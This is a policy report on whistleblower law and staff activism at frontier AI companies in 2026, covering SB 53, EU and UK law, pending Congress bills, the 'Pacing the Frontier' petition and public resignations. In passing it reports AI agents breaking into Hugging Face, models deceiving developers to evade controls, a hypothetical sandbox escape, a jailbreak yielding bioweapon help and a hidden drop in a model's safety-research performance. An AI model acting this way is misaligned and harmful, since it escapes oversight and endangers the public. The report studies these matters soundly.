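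The section does not protect employees who report a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a company whose own tests show that a model, with a little jailbreaking, can give a bad actor extremely effective help with a biological weapon. If releasing the model breaks no law and the company releases it anyway, it can legally fire a tester who tells the government. Many of the dangers that worry safety staff break no law, as the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued.

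Other laws protect employees who warn of danger even when there has been no violation. Bullock and Arnold (2025) list several in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on a draft study for the governor. These laws protect US government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" and railway workers who report a hazardous safety or security condition. Bullock and Arnold objected to the draft's suggestion that protection should depend on whether the company had broken its own policies, arguing that this would give companies a reason to adopt weak policies.

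### California's SB 53

A second law, written for AI, has covered employees in California since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The whistleblower chapter protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A red-teamer who finds a fault clearly qualifies, but a product engineer who happens to find the same fault may not. Contractors are not covered, although an early draft included them.

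The first of two things a covered employee may report is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, from a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading the control of its developer or user.

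These limits leave out some serious dangers. A model that gave terrorists excellent advice on ordinary explosives would not qualify, however many people it endangered, a gap the Institute for Law & AI had noticed in the draft. The threshold also depends more on the size of the possible disaster than on the expected loss. A near-certain cyberattack costing $900 million falls below it, while a 2% chance of a $2 billion attack, an expected loss of only $40 million, could meet it if a court considered 2% material.

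A covered employee may also report a violation of SB 53's own safety rules, which can be much easier to show. Large developers must follow the safety framework they publish, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they do. If a company's framework promises a certain test before release and the company skips it, an employee can report that without having to predict 50 deaths. Colleagues who are not covered employees can report the same violation under section 1102.5.

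This makes the wording of a framework legally important to staff, because a company that loosens its framework also reduces what its employees can safely report. Bullock and Arnold's worry about weak policies therefore applies to part of SB 53. However, the company has to publish its framework and explain material changes, so it also faces public criticism if it promises too little.

An employee may take a protected report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Journalists are not on the list. Read literally, the category of covered employees also excludes a compliance officer who has no responsibility for AI safety, even though the company may have told staff to report to that officer. A court might read the category more broadly, since the legislature instructed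 courts to interpret the act liberally.

Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Employees need only act in good faith to use it, and the company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

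If an employer retaliates, the employee can sue under the two-step test and recover legal fees. A judge can temporarily order the company to stop if there is reasonable cause to believe it broke the law, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten colleagues. The order stays in force during an appeal. SB 53 does not provide double back pay, but employees can combine its remedies with those of other California laws. The fine of up to $1 million applies to breaches of the safety and publication rules but not to retaliation.

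Developers must also report danger themselves. They have to notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

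The definition of a critical safety incident is strict. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is not known to have injured anyone, so it would probably qualify only as an incident in which a model deceived its developer to evade controls. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk. An employee who reported that OpenAI had failed to notify the state might reasonably believe the law required notice and still be wrong.

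No court is publicly known to have ruled on SB 53's whistleblower provisions. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employees' reports every year starting on 1 January 2027, so there are no official figures for the first year yet. The suit California filed against OpenAI in November is based on other laws.

### New York and Illinois

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, contains no whistleblower protection. An earlier version of the bill included it, but legislators removed it. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

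Staff in New York can use section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which legislators widened in 2022. It protects employees, former employees and individual contractors who tell a supervisor or a public body about conduct by their employer that they reasonably believe breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to notify the employer, unless, for example, the danger is imminent or they reasonably fear that the employer will destroy evidence. An employee who wins in court can get the job back with lost pay, and punitive damages if the retaliation was malicious or wilful.

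Illinois also has a frontier safety law, but employees there do not depend on it for protection because the state's general Whistleblower Act covers those who believe in good faith that an activity poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. A tester who warned about a legal but dangerous model would be better protected in New York or Illinois than under California's general law, although most of these testers work in California.

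### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 required member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The EU's AI Act added its own rules to the list from 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff, as well as colleagues who help them.

People can report a breach that has not happened yet if they have reasonable grounds to think it very likely. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. People can go to the authorities without using that channel first. If the authorities take no appropriate action in time, or the public faces imminent danger, a person may go to the press and keep their protection.

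The rule on proof favours the employee even more than California's. If someone shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the harm is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. Disclosing trade secrets in a report is also lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions.

The European AI Office, which supervises the largest models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. For the tool's first eight months, the EU Whistleblower Directive did not protect people whose reports concerned only the AI Act.

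The directive works through national laws, so a researcher in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report but probably cannot use French or Irish law to keep a Californian job. Protection is also limited because the AI Act excludes research and testing on a model before the company puts it on the market. But the Commission takes the view that some duties for the most capable models begin during training. It is unsettled how far the exclusion applies to a model that a company never intends to sell.

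Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, outside the EU. The United Kingdom's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects workers who make a report if they reasonably believe that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered and that the report is in the public interest. They are protected even if no law has been broken.

### The bills in Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of almost any company when they report to a regulator, the attorney general, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with power to act.

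The bill covers two kinds of problem. An "AI security vulnerability" is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) calls the danger standard the bill's defining feature, because an employee would not need to identify a broken law.

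Sayidali and colleagues contrast this with California's SB 53, which in their account protects safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold. Their account omits the law's second category, violations of its safety rules. They are right that the federal standard would cover many more dangers. But the federal bill's wording protects reports about a company's poor response to a danger, so a company might argue that it doesn't cover an employee who reports the danger on the first day, before any poor response has occurred. Congress could remove this doubt by protecting reports of the danger itself.

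An employee who faced retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay with interest, compensation and legal fees. No contract could waive these rights or force the employee into private arbitration. The ban on forced arbitration matters because federal law protects arbitration agreements, so states have little power to ban them, and because a company's reasons for a dismissal normally stay private in arbitration.

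The bill would give employees up to six years to sue, but they must first complain to the Department of Labor, under procedures from an aviation law that allows only 90 days to file. An employee who waited a year to see whether the company would relent could lose the claim.

*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, published by Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee, which has jurisdiction over it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips debate and a recorded vote but fails if a single senator objects. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), which does not report who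 blocked it.

Republican senators also blocked two other AI bills that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). One, by the Republican John Kennedy, would have required developers to install an emergency off switch. Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that Congress should understand the technology better first (Anews, 2026, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*). A Republican also blocked a safety bill by the Democrat Mark Warner, who promised to keep pressing for it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*).

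In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons also proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment gave the protections their best chance of a vote. Congress had not finished the bill by 1 December, when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described lawmakers still trying to add limits on chip exports to it.

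The broader FRONTIER Act, which House members from both parties introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the largest models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. That draft contained whistleblower protections, which Sayidali and colleagues considered weaker than Grassley's.

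Staff in California could lose some legal protection if the FRONTIER Act passed. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, according to Trahan's office, the act would put the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. General laws such as section 1102.5 would be at less risk than SB 53, which applies only to frontier developers. SB 53's whistleblower chapter might survive, depending on the act's final wording, but if the state's safety rules disappeared, employees could no longer report violations of them.

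Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. But according to Lau and colleagues, by 1 December Trahan was rewriting the bill so it would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after the bill's referral to two House committees in July.

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though their sponsors can reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. This may help Grassley's bill, which already has Democratic sponsors, but he will be in the minority, and a single senator could still block unanimous consent.

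### What securities law adds

Securities laws protect investors, so they cover an AI danger only when a company has misled investors about it. In such cases, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Securities and Exchange Commission pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the money it collects if the penalties exceed $1 million. Grassley's bill offers no rewards. On a $50 million penalty, the Dodd-Frank payment would be $5 million to $15 million, enough to replace even the equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked. However, payment can take years, and most tips earn nothing.

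Some of these rules apply to private companies. Selling shares to investors or employees on the basis of false statements can be fraud even if the shares don't trade on an exchange. The commission also bars any company from obstructing people who want to contact it about a possible violation. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing staff to give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI whistleblowers relied on the same rule in their 2024 complaint about the company's contracts.

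The Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018) that Dodd-Frank protects people from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The law therefore does not protect a researcher at a private company who tells only a manager that investors are being misled.

Once a company's shares are registered for public trading, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees who report internally. It covers reports of fraud against shareholders and breaches of Securities and Exchange Commission rules. An employee has 180 days to complain to the Department of Labor about retaliation. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the employee does not have to prove that the employer acted out of hostility. Employers also cannot force these claims into arbitration.

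A listing also gives employees more company statements to check. A public company must describe its main risks to investors and keep that description up to date. If it tells them it tests models in secure isolation, and an engineer knows the isolation has failed, the safety problem may also be a securities violation. Google, Meta and Microsoft are already public, and Anthropic was preparing to go public in the autumn of 2026. But a court may find that a small safety lapse at a company the size of Google does not matter to investors.

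The False Claims Act also applies to developers that sell to the US government. According to Legal 500, it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over fraud and keep part of the proceeds. An employee might use it if a company won a federal contract by lying about its safety tests.

### One warning under each law

Suppose an engineer running cybersecurity tests at a frontier developer in San Francisco notices that the test environment has a route to the internet. She thinks a capable model could find it and attack other companies, though nothing has happened yet. She tells her manager, who says the tests must go ahead, so she writes to the state attorney general. A week later the company fires her. Sayidali and colleagues consider a similar case, based on the Hugging Face break-in, and conclude that the employee's legal protection would be unclear.

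The table compares the laws on the assumption that she worked where each one applies and reported to an authority it recognises.

| Law | Would it protect her? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Only if weak containment breaks a law | Whether the company promised secure testing in its published framework |
| SB 53 | Possibly | Whether her job counts, and whether she can show either a catastrophic risk or a broken promise in the framework |
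| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Possibly | Whether hacking of this kind endangers public health or safety |
| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Possibly | The same, though a good-faith belief is enough |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Probably, for a model on the EU market | Whether the AI Act covers the test, which is doubtful for a pure research model |
| UK Public Interest Disclosure Act | Possibly | Whether she reasonably thought someone's health or safety was at risk |
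| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not in force) | Probably | Whether the manager's reply was a failure to respond appropriately |
| Dodd-Frank and Sarbanes-Oxley | Only if the company misled investors | What it told them about its testing, and whether its shares are publicly traded |

Her main difficulty under SB 53 is showing that the danger is large enough. The theft of private code from Hugging Face was serious, but no public account puts the damage anywhere near $1 billion. Her case would be stronger with evidence that the model could attack many companies at once, or systems that hospitals and power stations depend on. She would face a similar problem under the New York, Illinois and British laws, because stolen code does not by itself threaten anyone's health or safety.

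How an engineer words her warning could therefore decide whether she keeps her job. A court would have little basis for protecting her if she wrote only "This sandbox worries me." A dated message stating which part of the published framework the test breaches, how the model could get out and whom it could harm would fit several of these laws. Many engineers will not know this when they first raise a problem, and few would consult a lawyer about a faulty sandbox.

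Her colleagues might not have the same protection, even if they sent the same message. SB 53 would not cover a contractor who helped build the sandbox, and it might not cover an engineer on another team. Grassley's bill would cover both.

### Trade secrets, vague standards and mistaken reports

Companies object that staff could use a broad law to give away valuable secrets. The Institute for Law & AI takes this objection seriously. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a developer could hire a rival's engineer and learn the rival's methods, and published details of a dangerous ability could help people misuse it.

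The usual reply to this objection is to protect confidential reports to the government but not publication. SB 53 does this, exempts the reports from California's public records law, and directs officials to consider trade secrets and security before passing a report on. Bullock and Arnold recommend a secure government hotline, which would also help reports reach someone who can understand them. The objection applies more strongly to Grassley's bill because it would let staff report to any member of Congress, and members sometimes publish what they learn.

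Staff worry that a company could sue them for revealing trade secrets even if it could not legally fire them. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to a person who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Someone who reports a danger that breaks no law may not be covered. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, so a company could argue that revealing the secret was itself unlawful. Congress would need to extend the immunity to reports of dangers that break no law for the bill to work as its supporters intend.

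The second objection is that nobody knows what a "substantial and specific danger" is. Courts have interpreted the phrase for decades in cases about federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues point out that the courts have not required the danger to be catastrophic. In one case, Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, lost her job after she told The Washington Post that a shortage of officers was endangering the public. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the board hearing her case should consider how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. The board ordered her reinstatement in 2011, more than six years after her dismissal.

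Those factors are easier to apply to a shortage of police officers than to an untested AI model. A safety researcher may fear a harm that is improbable, several years away and extremely serious, and experts may disagree about its likelihood, timing and severity. Judges have tended not to protect warnings about speculative dangers. The phrase is therefore less vague than critics suggest, but it may protect fewer warnings about AI than supporters hope. SB 53's numerical thresholds look more precise, but an employee still has to guess whether an attack that has never happened would cause more than $1 billion in damage.

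Some reports will be wrong, and a mistaken warning can delay useful work and damage colleagues' reputations. An employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work might also report a danger to make dismissal harder. The two-step test gives such a person an advantage, because the company must meet the higher standard of proof. A company that recorded the poor work before the report should usually be able to meet that standard. SB 53 also lets a company discipline an employee for unrelated conduct while a court's temporary order is in force.

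An honest mistake also does limited harm, because a whistleblower law protects the employee's job but does not require officials to believe the report or halt a launch. If employees had to be right to be protected, most would wait for proof, which in the engineer's case would come only when the break-in happened.

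## Petitions, staff organisations and public resignations

Whistleblower laws protect someone who reports a specific danger or violation. They do little for hundreds of employees who think their whole industry is moving too fast, because often no company has broken a law and no regulator has the power to slow the industry down. These employees have turned to open letters and public resignations and, since September 2026, to an organisation that recruits across companies.

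### How organisers collect signatures

Organisers begin by writing a demand that many people can accept. A vague demand attracts more signatures, but its recipient can more easily claim to have met it. Thirteen people signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, which asked companies for four specific commitments. More than a thousand signed the largest petition of 2026, which asked for much less.

Signing a petition is much riskier for the first few people than for the thousandth. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modelled this kind of decision in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose 100 employees agree with a petition, but each will sign only after a certain number of colleagues have. The first needs no other signatures, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to 99. All 100 end up signing. But if the second person needs two signatures instead of one, the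 petition stops at a single signature, even though opinion in the company has barely changed.

Organisers can avoid this by collecting names privately and promising to publish them only if, say, 50 people sign. Everyone who needs 49 or fewer colleagues to sign with them can then sign at once, and in this example the other 50 sign after the first 50 names are published. Anonymous signatures reduce the risk further, but readers must then trust the organisers to check that each signer works at the company.

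In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. It does not protect managers, and it may not cover a campaign about a product's danger to the public.

How seriously a company takes a petition depends on what the signers might do next. If most of the staff threaten to leave, the company could lose its business within days. A letter from a small minority puts pressure on the company more slowly, through press coverage, its effect on recruitment, and managers who privately agree with it.

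### Pacing the Frontier

The petition *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face break-in. Organisers had gathered names beforehand, and the petition had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

The letter's signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for people to understand or control the results. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signers therefore ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" to pace automated AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz, who reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that this is a request to prepare for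 a slowdown, not to begin one.

The list had 1,224 names a day later and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison quoted the site's count. On the first evening Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz quotes, compared the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
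| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

These shares are rough because LinkedIn profiles are an imperfect staff list and include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. If half of the 26,259 people do technical work and nearly all the signers came from that half, about 8% of technical staff signed.

Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Anthropic's signatories included its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. OpenAI's included its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, and its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta's chief scientist also signed. Hardly anyone from xAI appears to have signed.

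The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list in *Pacing the Frontier*, with comments from 70 signers, who gave very different reasons. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, thought the idea of pacing needed a much clearer definition. Because people with such different views signed the same sentence, the number of signatures doesn't show how many signers would support an actual slowdown.

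Some signers valued the list as a way to let their colleagues know that others were worried too. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, wrote that people in rival companies and countries can coordinate once they know this about each other.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the petition. Anthropic said its own research on AI systems improving themselves pointed to the same need. OpenAI said AI development might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

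The petition is an unusual example of staff pressure because some company leaders, who would normally be its target, signed it. It was addressed to the US government, so both companies could support it without changing any of their training runs. A month later, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

Executive support made signing safer for everyone else. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, almost a quarter, withheld their names. Some may have feared their managers, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers. Staff who wanted a slowdown could also cite that support, since a manager at OpenAI who dismissed the idea would now be contradicting the chief scientist. The petition is best understood as a joint industry appeal with unusually broad staff support. It shows what many employees believe, but it didn't test whether they could make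 an employer do something it didn't want to do.

### Three letters that did oppose someone

OpenAI staff collectively pressed their board to reverse a decision in November 2023, though not over safety. On Friday 17 November, the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, most of the company had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced Altman's return with a largely new board.

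Investors and Microsoft were pressing for the same outcome, but the letter made the board's position hopeless, because holding out would have left the company with almost no staff. Employees had shown more power than they ever have at a frontier developer, and they used it to defeat the only body that could dismiss the chief executive. Many signers had money at stake, since OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Business Insider later reported that some employees had felt pressured to sign.

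A small share of Google's staff won a partial victory in 2018. In April, several thousand employees asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and to promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

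In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting the principles, Google removed the list of uses it had ruled out. Two of its AI leaders wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Google had also become less tolerant of protest. In April 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government.

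| Letter | Signers | Share of staff | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | About 4,000 | About 5% | Some resignations | Google let the contract lapse and adopted principles, then loosened them in 2025 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 700 | More than 90% | Nearly everyone would leave | Altman returned within days |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,134 on the first day | About 4% at three companies | None | Both leading companies endorsed it |

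Former employees cannot threaten to leave, so they need help from someone with power over the company. In April 2025, ten former OpenAI employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose states supervise the assets of OpenAI's nonprofit. They asked the attorneys general to stop a planned restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business.

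In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general. The former employees were among many critics of the plan, including Elon Musk, who was suing to block it. Unlike most other critics, they could describe how the company had used its charitable mission to recruit them. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's board and took a stake of about 26%.

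### What a public resignation gains and gives up

A person who resigns can speak without asking the communications department, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. Giving up a large salary also makes their warning more believable. But they lose any vote in meetings, the chance to run tests, and access to the company's newest models and inside information. Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get* treats the insider's advantage as a head start, measured in months, over well-informed outsiders. A two-month head start matters more when progress is fast, so an expert who leaves now goes out of date sooner than one who left in 2020.

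The best-known departures of 2024 were Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's superalignment team. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never kept this promise, and the company disbanded the team after less than a year. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and he joined Anthropic. Eleven days after his posts, OpenAI's board announced a Safety and Security Committee, with Altman as a member. The scandal over exit contracts broke in the same fortnight, so Leike's influence on the board's decision is hard to isolate.

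Early in 2026 three more people resigned and publicly explained why. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, wrote in February that the world was in peril but made no specific charge against the company. The other two objected to particular decisions by OpenAI, which gave the company something definite to answer. Zoë Hitzig left the same week as Sharma over advertising in ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, left in March over its agreement with the Pentagon.

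### Jacob Coxon leaves Anthropic

Jacob Coxon's resignation reached far more people than any of these. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and had signed *Pacing the Frontier*. By most accounts, he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving because AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake. He wrote that Anthropic's staff had, but that they were locked in a race because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

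Coxon's posts had more than 100 million views within days, according to *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026). He was not a well-known researcher and revealed no secret document. The timing helped him because the public had spent the summer reading about AI agents that broke into companies.

It also helped that people still at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees are more worried. He said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Joe Benton, who had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before Coxon, said AI companies were underinvesting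 in safety and that he would work on independent evaluations (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*).

Staff at other companies joined in. Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind wrote that he worried AI would kill everyone. A New York Times article reprinted by The Irish Times drew on accounts from a dozen employees of four companies. Six said some staff were now urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. One Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues that Coxon had taken "the group chat public".

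That week Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though he did not want to halt training. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among developers in democratic countries, and coordinating with authoritarian governments where possible. Altman and Musk publicly agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

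Amodei's essay came four days after Coxon's posts, but he attributed his change of mind to AI speeding up its own development and to the Hugging Face break-in, which he said had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks. The resignation probably affected when the executives spoke, and perhaps how strongly, but their views had been moving that way since at least July, when Amodei signed the petition.

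### What the companies did next

Anthropic immediately committed to the first of Amodei's steps, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Both have since let evaluators in, but with less access than they had promised. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz attributes this to their need to protect intellectual property.

Anthropic continued to release models after Amodei's essay, with Claude Opus 5.5 ten days later and two more on 9 November. It first sold shares to the public on 19 November.

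On 30 November, Amodei called for legislation and described further voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved more than 100 people to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it to make future models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model* (Gupta).

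If a developer finished a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day waiting period would lengthen the cycle by at most 12%, and a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by at most 50% to 75%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model while they waited.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary, points out that outsiders never saw the original November date and cannot confirm the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, describing it as a business risk. The author accepts that the schedule changed in some way, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but objects that Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is finished. Anthropic's shares rose on the day the essay was published, but index funds had to buy them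 that day, so the rise does not show what investors thought of the delay.

Some staff asked in September for training to stop, but neither company has stopped it. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The petition was aimed at the government, which gave a mixed response. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and China's leadership dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook". But later in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and six companies signed its accord on safety controls. A hotline could help in a crisis, but it doesn't give anyone the means to slow development, which is what the petition's signers requested.

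### The staff coalition and the recorded testimonies

On 10 September Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. It aims to win stronger safeguards and to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin suggested that anyone at an AI company might be wondering whether to leave, and encouraged those who stay to consider how they could use their leverage.

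Unlike a petition, a permanent organisation can keep a record of what a company promised and check it against what the company did a year later, when the signers of an old letter have moved on. It also lets staff of different companies compare how their employers behave, within the limits of confidentiality. But it would need enough members in important jobs to make a threat credible, and The New York Times gave no membership figure.

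Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, publishes video interviews with current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on its website frominside.ai. It had released 12 of its 22 recordings when Smartmania covered the series in a Czech report, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind, put it at 10% or more and called that absurdly high.

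Palisade admits that its sample is unrepresentative. It found people through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and safety teams are over-represented. A broader survey by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 got 1,489 answers to a question about the chance of extinction or similarly permanent harm. The median answer was 10% and the average was 18%. This survey reduces the selection problem but doesn't remove it, because only about a tenth of the people invited took part and worried researchers may have been keener to reply.

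### Whether to stay or leave

Nanda told Palisade that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the danger. Safety staff who stay can design the tests, argue over results and notice when a colleague's experiment goes wrong. If the most worried employees leave, the company keeps building with less worried ones. Safety staff's access is also hard to replace, since an outsider could not have found the hidden fall in Astra's performance on safety research.

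One argument for leaving is that a respected safety team may help a company hire, sell and reassure regulators, even if the company overrules the team whenever they disagree. High pay and friendly colleagues can also make it harder for employees to judge the company fairly. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic employee, told Palisade he had left because AI development needs real government oversight.

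The effect of resigning depends largely on the job. Coxon worked on making models more capable, so by leaving he stopped doing work he considered dangerous, although Anthropic could hire someone else to do it. A red-teamer who resigns removes a check on the company and might be replaced by someone less stubborn. The disagreement between people like Nanda and people like Ladish is over whether good safety work inside a company lowers the risk by more than that company's progress raises it, and nobody has a convincing way to measure either effect.

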